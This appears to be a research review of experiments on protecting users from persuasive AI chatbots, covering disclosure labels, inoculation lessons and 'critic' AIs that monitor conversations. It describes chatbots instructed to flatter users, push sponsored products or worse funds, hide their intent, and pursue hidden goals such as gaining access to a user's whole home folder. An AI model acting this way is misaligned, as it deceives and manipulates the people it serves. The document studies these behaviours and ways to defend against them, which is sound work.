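The figures are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets. The paper's title looks too strong given these results. The effect on believing oneself in the right is not much smaller than the effect on seeing the chatbot as objective. One falls just short of statistical significance and the other just reaches it, which is poor evidence that they differ. The researchers had also decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For believing oneself in the right, the data don't meet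 that standard for either warning about flattery. They do, however, rule out a useful effect of the longer warning on willingness to repair the conflict.

We also don't know what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed, because every participant talked to a flattering chatbot. A reduction of 0.09 standard deviations would be nearly half of the effect, as good as the political warnings, if flattery raises people's belief that they are right by 0.2 standard deviations, but less than a tenth if flattery raises it by a full standard deviation. An additional group with a neutral chatbot would have shown how large flattery's effect was.

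Flattery may still be harder to resist. The warnings did not reduce people's feeling that the chatbot understood and cared about them, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may influence people more through that feeling than through their judgment of its reliability. They cite earlier research in which flattery affected people's behavior even when they recognized it as insincere. People also tend to think that biases affect others more than themselves, so a user may accept that the chatbot flatters people but make an exception for herself.

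A warning about flattery may not fully protect even a perfect reasoner. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who update by Bayes' rule and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still make them very confident in false beliefs. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, warning the simulated users did not solve the problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow's guarantee that listening does no harm holds only on average, so individual conversations can still go badly. It also requires the receiver to know the persuader's rule exactly, but a notice that a chatbot "may" flatter users leaves them to guess how often it does.

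### Shopping with a biased assistant

Sellers used disclosures long before AI companies did, and the most familiar is the "Sponsored" label. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this label on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book to receive from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with no significant differences among them.

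| How the participant shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
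| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Together, the warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant. Based on the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from a drop of about 12.5 points to a rise of 1 point. Active promotion had raised the share by 34.4 points compared with neutral descriptions, so a warning as effective as the political ones would have lowered it by about 17 points, which the data make very unlikely. The labeled and unlabeled groups came from separate experiments a few weeks apart, which weakens the comparison.

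Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's reasoning. The transcripts suggest a more specific explanation. The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly, but the best predictor of a sponsored choice was how they described the other books, either with caveats or in a flat sentence or two. These are correlations, since the researchers did not control which tactics a chatbot used. If these descriptions did influence shoppers, the labels missed them, because they marked only the sponsored books and not the faint praise for the others. Some chatbots even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

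The chatbots that hid their intent personalized their pitches about half as often as those that didn't, and wrote fuller descriptions of the other books. This reduced their persuasive effect by 20 points, but they still steered noticeably more people than a neutral chatbot, and only 14.6% of their users reported any bias.

Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. When the researchers revealed which books they had been promoting and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the "Sponsored" labels from the start, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

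### Advice from a bank with an interest

A reader steered toward a sponsored novel may enjoy it as much as any other. To measure harm, researchers need a choice with a right answer, which is what Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed. Each investor first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3%. Someone who invests x per period ends up with an amount proportional to:

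Fund A: 0.91 × (x − 2)

Fund B: 0.97 × (x − 6)

The two funds are equal when x is about 66.7. Fund A is better below that, and Fund B is better above it. When x is 100, Fund A's figure is 89.2 and Fund B's is 91.2. The rise or fall of the index multiplies both figures by the same factor, so it doesn't change which fund is better. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

Others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, instructed to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. For half of them, the chatbot had no stated owner. The other half learned that it belonged to their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. They did not learn which fund earned the bonus or how large it was. A further group got advice from a human participant with the same kind of bonus, disclosed in the same way.

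| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The difference between the two columns, which measures the adviser's total influence, was 52.8 percentage points without the disclosure and 54.8 with it. Greubel and colleagues had expected the disclosure to make investors more skeptical. If it had worked as well as the political warnings, the difference would have been about 26 points.

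People's ability to choose the better fund gave them little protection against the bank's chatbot. Among those who had invested enough for Fund B to be the better choice, 87.7% picked it on their own, but only 47.9% did when the chatbot recommended Fund A.

However, investors learned both that the bank had an interest and that the chatbot came from a bank, which some may have taken as a sign of expertise. If the bank's name raised their trust and the bonus lowered it, the two effects could have canceled out. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test a bank chatbot without a bonus.

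### Ratings of an AI are a poor guide to its influence

These experiments suggest that asking people how much they trust an AI after a warning would often give a misleading picture of whether the warning worked, although it would be much cheaper than measuring the AI's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners lowered trust in a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence. Orchinik and Rand's warnings cut the chatbot's influence by about half but barely changed trust in generative AI. The two teams asked about trust in different things, one in a particular chatbot and the other in the technology, but a company that tracked only trust would have misjudged both warnings.

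In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade both raised people's sense of manipulation, by 0.36 standard deviations, and lowered the chatbot's influence, by 0.25. It also changed their ratings more than the banners about flattery did, so the apparent gap between ratings and influence may exist partly because those banners were weak.

Satisfaction does not reveal much either. Investors gave the bank's chatbot an average of 3.98 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.76 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could trigger an audit. But the difference is so small that an auditor would need many customers' ratings to detect it, and no single customer could tell from her own satisfaction whether the chatbot was promoting the worse fund.

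### What separates the political warnings from the rest?

According to the persuasion knowledge model, a warning should work when it tells people something new. That fits the failure of the AI label but not the result of the shopping experiment. Only 22.3% of unwarned shoppers noticed any bias, so the warning was news to most people, yet it barely helped. In the political experiment, the disclosure was only partly news. People who saw no notice already scored about 4.6, above the midpoint, on a 7-point scale of how aware they were of a persuasion attempt, and the full disclosure raised this only to about 5.2.

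A notice's content may matter more than whether it surprises people. Both successful notices described how the chatbot would try to persuade people, either by selecting information to favor one side or by citing facts and experts to support a stated position. A "Sponsored" label or a disclosed bonus reveals only a motive, so readers have to work out how it affected the message. However, the warnings about flattery also described a method, and they had a small effect at best.

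That exception could reflect the difference between an argument and a compliment. A person who knows that an argument is one-sided can look for the other side, and the participants in the British experiment said they did. When a chatbot tells her she behaved reasonably, she has nothing to argue with and would like to believe it. Ibrahim and colleagues also mention a study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels failed to stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. If that result holds up, the problem is flattery rather than personal subjects. But the shopping and investment chatbots did argue, so flattery explains only some of the failures.

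Those two experiments measured choices, whereas the political ones mostly measured opinions on a sliding scale. Suppose an investor starts out undecided, at 50%, and a chatbot raises her confidence in Fund A to 80%. A warning that halves the effect leaves her at 65%, and she still buys Fund A. The warning changed her opinion as much as it did in the political experiments, but it didn't change her choice. If most of the investors were like her, the results would not conflict. Orchinik and Rand included one real choice, the $100 donation, but averaged it with four opinion questions. This explanation doesn't account for the flattery experiment, which asked for ratings and still found no clear effect.

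People who distrust a chatbot also differ in whether they have an opinion to fall back on. Someone who distrusts its case for a new housing policy can keep the opinion she already had without checking any of its claims. A shopper still has to choose from thousands of books, and an investor still has to compare two fee schedules, so they may prefer biased help to none. If this is right, a warning should help people with a firm view the most. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the reaction to their disclosure depended on a person's initial support for the policy, but they tested this for anger and counterarguing, and reported no such test for the attitude shift itself.

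Being able to check the advice was apparently not enough. The investors had all the numbers they needed and could have settled the question with a calculator, but they may not have known which calculation to do. A warning with the formula, or with a tool for computing the result, would be a fairer test of whether checking helps.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in subject, model, wording, outcome and participants. None of them tested the same warning with a political chatbot, a flattering chatbot and a sales chatbot. The shopping and investment experiments asked people afterward how confident they were in their choice, but neither measured how strongly people leaned toward each option before and after the chatbot's advice, so they can't show whether a notice weakened the advice's effect without changing the choice.

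The most successful notice, from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, also combined several disclosures. A single card gave the chatbot's goal, its position, its method, its exact instructions and the order to conceal them. That last item may account for much of the effect, since people may react strongly to learning that a chatbot has been told to hide something from them. Only the position has been tested separately, by Orchinik and Rand, and their test was too imprecise to settle whether disclosing it matters. A regulator who wanted a one-line notice therefore couldn't tell which of these items to include.

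The political chatbots were also not told that people had been warned. A deployed chatbot probably would be, because its operator can include that in its instructions. It could then openly admit that it is trying to persuade and argue that the facts support its position anyway. The shopping chatbots that presented sponsorship as a selling point suggest that models will come up with such replies without much help.

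### Repetition and dishonest operators

These experiments all measured the effect of a notice on people who saw it once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may weaken as users get used to the notice. People may already have stopped looking at AI labels, since so many remembered a label that was never there. Users could also start ignoring intent disclosures if every customer service chatbot carried one. Reserving them for chatbots instructed to change opinions or sell products would at least slow this.

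A disclosure of intent also depends on the operator telling the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose making such disclosures binding and open to audit, with the European Union's rules on political advertising as a model. Those rules, which do not cover chatbots, require political advertisements to be labelled as political, name their sponsor and explain any targeting that relies on personal data.

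Operators would have a motive to evade a disclosure rule, and it would be strongest where disclosure protects people most. In the British experiment, disclosure halved the campaign's persuasive effect, and people found its methods less acceptable and supported tougher penalties. In the shopping experiment, an openly labeled chatbot sold more sponsored books than one that hid its intent, by 55.5% to 40.7%. A bookseller could therefore comply and lose little, while a political campaign would lose a great deal.

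A general warning avoids this problem, because a school, a browser or an election authority can issue it without the operator's cooperation. But people can't learn from it which chatbots to be wary of, so someone who heeds it will apply it to both a campaign's chatbot and an honest one.

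## Does teaching people about manipulation in advance protect them?

*Inoculation*, also called prebunking, warns people about manipulation and also gives them practice in dealing with it, which a warning alone does not. Before they meet the real thing, people learn that someone may try to manipulate them, then see a weak version of the attempt, with an explanation of what is wrong with it. Psychologists have tried this on tens of thousands of people with news headlines and social media posts, but have only begun to try it with AI chatbots.

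### How inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. A vaccine exposes the body to a virus too weak to cause illness, and the body builds defenses against it. McGuire thought that a weak attack on a belief might likewise lead a person to prepare defenses against a stronger attack.

Inoculation begins with a *threat*, a warning that the person's view is open to attack, which gives her a reason to prepare. She then sees a weakened example of the attack and a refutation that explains why it fails. Last, she practices, either by thinking up replies or by applying the refutation to new examples. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton, 2020) treats the warning and the refutation as the core of the method. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026), McGuire and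 later researchers found that inoculation protected people better than giving them more reasons for what they already believed.

Some inoculations refute a particular claim, such as the claim that scientists disagree about what causes global warming. Whoever writes the inoculation has to know the claim in advance, which is a serious limitation when a language model can produce a new argument for every user. Others teach people to recognize a manipulation technique used in arguments on many subjects, so that they can spot it in new messages.

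Lessons also differ in how much people have to do. In *Combining different inoculation types to increase student engagement*, Trecek-King and Cook (2023) call a lesson passive if students receive the refutation and active if they help produce it. The best-known active lesson is *Bad News*, a free online game in which players run a fake news operation on a simulated social network. Over six levels, they learn by using six manipulation techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonating experts.

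The evidence is unclear on whether active lessons work better than passive ones. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculation improved people's ability to tell credible information from false information by 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.28), a small effect. On some measures, passive lessons and lessons about particular claims did better. However, Lu and colleagues counted videos as active, on the theory that they prompt people to respond in their heads, so their comparison doesn't really test whether producing a refutation works better than reading one.

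### A lesson on false dilemmas

A false dilemma presents two options as if they were the only ones. One example is the claim in a headline that "we either need to improve our education system or deal with crime," when a city can do both. A lesson on this technique warns people that they will meet it online, explains that it works by hiding the other options, and shows a harmless, funny example. People who later read an "either/or" claim can then ask whether both halves might be true, or neither.

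Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, worked with Google's Jigsaw unit to make a 90-second cartoon on false dilemmas and four more on other manipulation techniques. In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of the cartoons or a video about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each randomly shown in either a manipulative version or a neutral one of similar content and length. The researchers measured the gap between people's ratings of the manipulative and neutral posts. The table gives the improvement, in standard deviations, for the first five experiments.

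| Technique | Recognizing the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False dilemmas | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

The effect is smaller the less the question resembles the lesson, averaging about 0.50 for recognition, 0.21 for trust and 0.17 for sharing. Recognition is also close to a vocabulary test. Someone who has just watched a video defining a false dichotomy has an obvious advantage when asked whether a post "contains a false dichotomy". A person who never learned the term might distrust the post just as much. The trust ratings are therefore better evidence that the lesson changed how people read.

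The team then ran two of the cartoons as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, the researchers showed some of these viewers a single headline and asked which technique it used, if any. They collected 11,432 answers from viewers and 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the cartoons. Viewers identified the technique about 5% more often. The effect size was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. It was 0.13 for the false dilemma cartoon and 0.05 for the one on emotional language.

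At about five cents a view, even a small effect might be worth paying for. But every test headline contained a manipulation technique, so viewers who had only become more suspicious of headlines would also have scored better. The two groups may also have differed, because viewers could skip the advertisement, and people who choose to watch 30 seconds of a cartoon about manipulation may be more attentive than the average user. With an effect this small, a modest difference in attentiveness could account for much of it.

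### Engaging with misinformation and believing it

Few people on social media stop to classify the posts they read, so it matters whether inoculation also changes which posts they engage with. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in the UK a simulated social media site containing real misinformation. Both inoculation and tags marking posts as false reduced engagement with the misinformation, and inoculation reduced it more. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, found that a lesson on emotional manipulation reduced engagement with manipulative posts in an artificial feed, but not in a feed of real tweets.

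Inoculation may change what people read more than how they react to it. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) warned people about dubious experts. The lesson steered them away from unreliable sources but did not neutralize the misinformation. If the same holds for chatbots, a lesson might lead some people to leave the conversation before the chatbot starts arguing, and experiments that require everyone to finish the conversation would miss that benefit.

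A more basic problem is that a manipulative message can be true. One of the YouTube headlines described a sick old man or woman who begged for help and got "TERRIBLE medical care only after ENORMOUS wait." The capital letters are there to provoke anger, but a reader can't tell from them whether the events happened. Like an AI label, emotional language is evidence against a headline only if it appears more often with false headlines than with true ones.

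*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, by Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, reports five experiments. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, a video on emotional language helped people spot emotional manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. Their judgments of truth improved only when they also received an *accuracy prompt*, which draws attention to whether content is accurate. The prompt did not work alone either. The researchers suspect that people browsing social media often don't think about accuracy at all. That would explain why the video failed alone, but it is harder to see why the prompt did.

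### Twenty climate tweets in a row

The largest international test had disappointing results. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) recruited 6,816 people for *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*. Most of them read 20 real tweets attacking climate science or policy and rated how they felt about climate action on a 100-point scale after each one. People who read the tweets without any inoculation ended up about 8 points less favorable than a group that saw no tweets.

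Six other groups first read a short text. Each text warned that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics, and then added something different:

- the near-unanimous agreement of climate scientists
- reasons to trust those scientists
- an honest account of the costs of climate action
- a moral appeal
- advice to ask how accurate each claim is
- the pleasures of a greener life

None of the texts clearly protected people's feelings about climate action, their beliefs about climate change, or their willingness to do a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

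The texts may still have given some protection. For each one, the researchers could rule out a protective effect of 0.20 standard deviations or more on feelings about climate action. But the tweets had worsened those feelings by only 0.33 standard deviations, so a text could have prevented a third of the damage and its effect would still have counted as negligible on this test. The best estimate is that the text about the pleasures of a greener life prevented about 2.4 of the 8 points of damage.

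The texts were also a weak form of inoculation. None used an example of a misleading argument to show what was wrong with it, and several mainly gave more reasons to support climate action, the approach that McGuire had found inferior. Five of the six did increase people's stated motivation to resist persuasion, but that evidently wasn't enough to make them resist it.

The advice about accuracy clearly helped on one measure. When participants later sorted 20 statements about climate into true and false, those who had read the advice got 0.36 more right on average, about as much as the tweets had lowered scores. Together with the result from Pennycook and colleagues, this suggests that getting people to think about accuracy helps in a way that a warning or a lesson on technique does not.

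An unplanned analysis found that five of the six texts protected people against the first tweet, but this advantage had mostly disappeared by the twentieth. This suggests the protection may not last through a conversation with an AI, in which people may read dozens of claims.

### How quickly people forget

Most studies test people minutes after the lesson. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants in total, that tracked the effect for about a month. The lessons were a text about a single climate claim, the *Bad News* game, and the cartoon on emotional language. Some participants also got a booster lesson after eight or nine days.

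| Lesson | Effect right away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text refuting a climate claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Cartoon on emotional language | 0.30 | Not given | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The figures are in standard deviations and can be compared across a row but not down a column, because each lesson had a different test. In the text experiment, people estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming. A misleading petition lowered their average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5%. Among people who read the inoculation before the petition, the average rose from 84.7% to 92.1%, presumably because the text had taught them something about how far scientists agree. The game's large initial effect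 was on how reliable people found misleading posts, and players could rate those posts as less reliable just by trusting all posts less.

In their discussion, Maertens and colleagues write that the cartoon's effect lost significance within two weeks, but their own experiment with 2,220 people found it still significant after 29 days. A lasting effect is harder to defend for the game *Bad News*. Van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2020 that the game's effect could last for months, but repeated testing may be part of the explanation, since Maertens and colleagues believe that quizzing people about manipulative posts itself works as a booster.

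Maertens and colleagues conclude that the effect lasts as long as people remember the lesson. People who remembered more were better at resisting misinformation. A booster video that repeated how to spot emotional manipulation did much better (0.44) than one that only repeated the threat (0.26), so motivating people without teaching them what to look for again achieved little.

Some of their results fit this theory badly. Watching the original cartoon a second time improved people's memory of it slightly more than the special memory video did, but these people were hardly better at spotting manipulation than those who got no booster (0.25 against 0.23). A second round of *Bad News* also greatly improved players' memory of the lesson without restoring a significant effect. People may need to remember a lesson to use it, but they can evidently do well on a quiz about it and still fail to apply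 it.

### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a lesson directly against AI chatbots. In the 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, people play a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then learn to answer questions by imitating examples, and finally choose between two acceptable answers to earn a reward, as a model does when developers train it on human preferences. A wrong choice raises the player's error score or lowers the reward.

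In December 2025, 274 Americans either took the tutorial or watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then talked with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money from people for no particular cause, and the third helped people choose a hotel while favoring certain hotels.

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (p = .045), which means a smaller reduction in probability. Among people who had watched the history video, the chatbot that asked for money and offered nothing in return persuaded 32.4%. If the average effect applied to that chatbot, the tutorial would bring this down to about 22%. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 1% to a 66% reduction in the odds. Participants also knew that the payments were imaginary, although the researchers asked them to act as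 if they were real.

The researchers expected the tutorial to work by making people more knowledgeable about AI or less trusting of it, but neither factor explained its effect. People who took it rated their own AI literacy about 3.8 points higher on a scale with a maximum of 70, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups.

Another explanation is that the tutorial also inoculated players against manipulation. Along with the material on training, it showed them manipulative messages, had them produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and demonstrated how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details. This resembles *Bad News*, where people learn techniques by using them. The history video contained nothing similar, so the experiment can't show whether people benefited from learning how models work or from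 practicing persuasion. Testing a version of the tutorial without the persuasion exercises would distinguish between these explanations.

The tutorial reduced persuasion by all three chatbots, including the one collecting for a children's charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance, but they see some hope in the amounts people gave. Among those who agreed to pay, trained people gave more than untrained people to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). However, these averages cover only people the chatbot had persuaded, and those people may have differed between the two groups from the start.

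### Reading about AI is not enough

A shorter lesson did worse. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high school seniors a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it properly. The students then solved math puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. But it made them ignore correct recommendations more often, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, so it apparently made them doubt ChatGPT more without helping them judge which recommendations were right.

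This study didn't test resistance to persuasion in the usual sense, since ChatGPT wasn't trying to persuade anyone. But it suggests that knowing that AI can make mistakes won't help people who can't tell which answers are wrong. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop with hands-on practice did improve how 116 students aged 13 to 15 judged AI answers in a science task. As with LLMimic, people's ratings of their own abilities were a poor guide to how they performed.

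Komissarov argues that practice separates the successful lessons from the text that failed. He thinks a student who has fallen for a fact invented by AI, and been slightly embarrassed by it, is better prepared than one who has only heard that AI invents facts. He bases this on informal observation of his own courses and calls the idea untested for AI. The studies of LLMimic, the workshop and the ChatGPT text also differ in the participants' ages, the length of the lesson and the task, so practice is only one possible reason for their different results.

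Flattery is a particular problem for inoculation. McGuire's method protects a belief that a person already holds against attack, but a flattering chatbot agrees with the person. Komissarov notes that flattery is a by-product of training models to win users' approval, not a hostile strategy. Users need to learn when to trust agreement, and refuting an argument can't teach them that. Warning labels don't teach it either, which may be why the labels in Marvel and Ju's study failed.

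Training users can change the chatbot's behavior even where it doesn't make them more skeptical. In a study by Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, people worked through a ranking problem with an AI. Users' mistakes carried over into the AI's feedback and made the final answers worse. Lessons in AI literacy and prompt writing reduced how often the AI directly repeated a user's wrong ranking, but did not stop errors from spreading through the conversation in other ways.

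### Tricks and plausible facts

A reader can spot a false dilemma in a single sentence without knowing anything about the topic. AI persuasion often contains no such flaw, since the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were most persuasive when they used facts, most of them accurate. An invented statistic looks like a real one, and a true statistic that the model chose to support one side contains no error.

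Suppose a person trained to spot false dilemmas reads 100 arguments, 50 sound and 50 misleading, and rejects every one that contains a false dilemma. If 30 of the misleading arguments and 5 of the sound ones contain one, she correctly rejects 30 and correctly accepts 45, so she is right 75 times. Someone who accepts everything is right 50 times. Now suppose the persuader tells its model to stick to facts, and only 5 of the misleading arguments contain a false dilemma, the same number as in the sound ones. She is then right 50 times, no more often than someone who accepts everything, even though she is still as good at spotting false dilemmas.

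The training might even backfire if people take the absence of tricks as a sign of honesty. The LLMimic experiment contains a faint hint of this. People who had taken the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and more persuasive than others did, even though it was steering them toward particular hotels. They were still somewhat less likely to choose those hotels, so if the tutorial gave them false confidence, its other effects outweighed it.

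The LLMimic chatbots also relied on recognizable tactics more than a political chatbot full of statistics would. When the researchers had GPT-4o classify the hotel chatbot's sentences, it marked 15% as appeals to scarcity, such as suggesting that rooms are running out. A lesson in persuasion techniques should help with such appeals, but it is an open question whether LLMimic would help someone facing twenty relevant facts about housing policy.

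Unlike a social media post, a chatbot can also respond to objections. If someone who has learned about false dilemmas points out that a city could improve its schools and fight crime at the same time, the chatbot can agree, drop the point and move on to a better argument. The experiments with posts and headlines therefore tested people against manipulation that was much easier to resist.

A lesson better suited to AI persuasion would teach people about selective evidence. It might show them a one-sided list of true facts on a harmless subject, such as whether cats make better pets than dogs, and then have them compile the opposite list. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned selective evidence, and it seems to have worked without any example or exercise. An experiment comparing the warning alone with the warning plus the exercise would show whether the exercise is worth the extra time.

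Even a well-designed lesson about manipulation helps only if people remember it and recognize when they need it. Software that names the tactics during the conversation avoids both problems. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 488 people that such disclosures reduced the shift toward a manipulative chatbot's hidden goal by 78%.

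## Can a second AI that criticizes the first protect the receiver?

An *AI critic* is a second AI that watches a person's conversation with a persuasive AI and advises the person. In experiments published in 2026, critics greatly reduced the influence of manipulative chatbots. They also raised false alarms, and people tended to believe the critics even when the critics were wrong.

### How a critic works

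Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, built a critic from an ordinary language model and a page of instructions. It reads everything the user and the chatbot write to each other, but not the chatbot's private reasoning. After each message from the chatbot, it either stays silent or sends the user a note of two or three sentences, which the chatbot never sees. The note rates the risk as medium or high, explains the concern and suggests one thing to do. The critic can't block or change the chatbot's messages, and the user still makes the decision.

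The critic's instructions are to speak up about false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims, attempts to get around normal procedures, and pressure that grows after the user objects. It should stay silent if a request looks routine, the user is already handling the situation well, or the concern is only speculative.

A user could also challenge the chatbot directly, but this can backfire. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 management consultants who used GPT-4 to recommend an investment. When they questioned its answers, it defended its original conclusion with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may concede more readily. The researchers recommended checking an AI's answers outside the chat and having a separate AI criticize them.

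### Private warnings in four decisions

Wachowiak and colleagues had 120 people make four decisions, each with a chatbot's help. In two of them, chosen at random, the chatbot had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's task. In the other two it gave honest help. Some participants also had a critic, which ran on an older and weaker model than the chatbot. The manipulative chatbot got its intended decision 65.4% of the time without a critic and 30.4% of the time with one.

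| Decision | Hidden goal | Reduction in the chatbot's success | Effect of the critic when the chatbot was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which candidate to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) | It often mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |
| What files to share with a coding assistant | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points | Users tended to share single files or text instead of a folder |
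| Which business plan to pitch | The riskier plan | 38 points | More people chose the better plan |
| Which fund to invest in | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | It treated the case for the highest expected return as possible manipulation |

The critic helped least with hiring, where manipulation is hard to tell apart from ordinary advice, because any honest adviser comparing two candidates will mention the favorite's weaknesses. Manipulation is easier to spot when a coding assistant requests someone's whole home folder to build a simple website.

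The investment result is encouraging because Greubel and colleagues had found that telling investors about a bank's conflict of interest did not protect them. In one conversation, the critic told the user to stick to their own correct calculation of expected returns, which is more helpful than knowing that the adviser earns a fee. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two investment tasks differed in many other ways.

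Wachowiak and colleagues don't know which part of the critic protected people. The specific advice may have protected them, or the alerts may have worked regardless of their content. The mere presence of a critic may also have put people on their guard. A group with a critic that never sent an alert would have helped separate these explanations.

### What the false alarms cost

Unlike most experiments on warnings, which include only persuasive chatbots, this one also included honest ones, so it could test whether a critic puts people off good advice. When the chatbot was honest, people with a critic made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. The estimate comes from 240 conversations, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller.

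Whether the critic does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that following a manipulative chatbot and ignoring an honest one are equally bad mistakes. The critic prevents 35 mistakes in every 100 manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 in every 100 honest ones, so it helps overall only if at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If one in 20 is, the critic prevents about 2 mistakes in every 100 conversations and causes about 8.

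The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Giving a stranger access to every file on a computer could be a disaster, while sending an honest assistant one file at a time is a minor nuisance. A critic therefore makes most sense for decisions where manipulation would do great harm, even if it is rare.

### Simulations with models as users

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model played the user too. They covered 14 situations, including voting, sales and access to classified files. In the main set of simulations, the manipulative models reached their hidden goals 34.7% of the time without a critic and 12.3% with one. The critic also reduced the success rate of honest assistants by 14.8 percentage points, a larger drop than with people. By the same calculation as before, the critic would do more good than harm only if at least about two in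 five conversations were manipulative.

The simulations allowed the team to compare critics of different strength:

| Critic | Success of the manipulative model |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (no more capable than the simulated user) | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| Strong (as capable as the persuader) | 10.8% |

Most of the benefit came from having any critic at all. This matters because the companies whose chatbots need monitoring may also have the most capable models, and an outsider might have only a weaker model to monitor them.

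Manipulative models succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the critic could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed risk warning. But simply telling the simulated user to be skeptical worked about as well as some of the critics, though several critics did better.

These results may not carry over to people. The simulated users followed the critic's advice against a manipulative model much more closely than the human participants did, and no single model predicted human decisions well. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulations to compare designs rather than to estimate how easily people can be manipulated.

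### Immediate warnings, briefings and forced reflection

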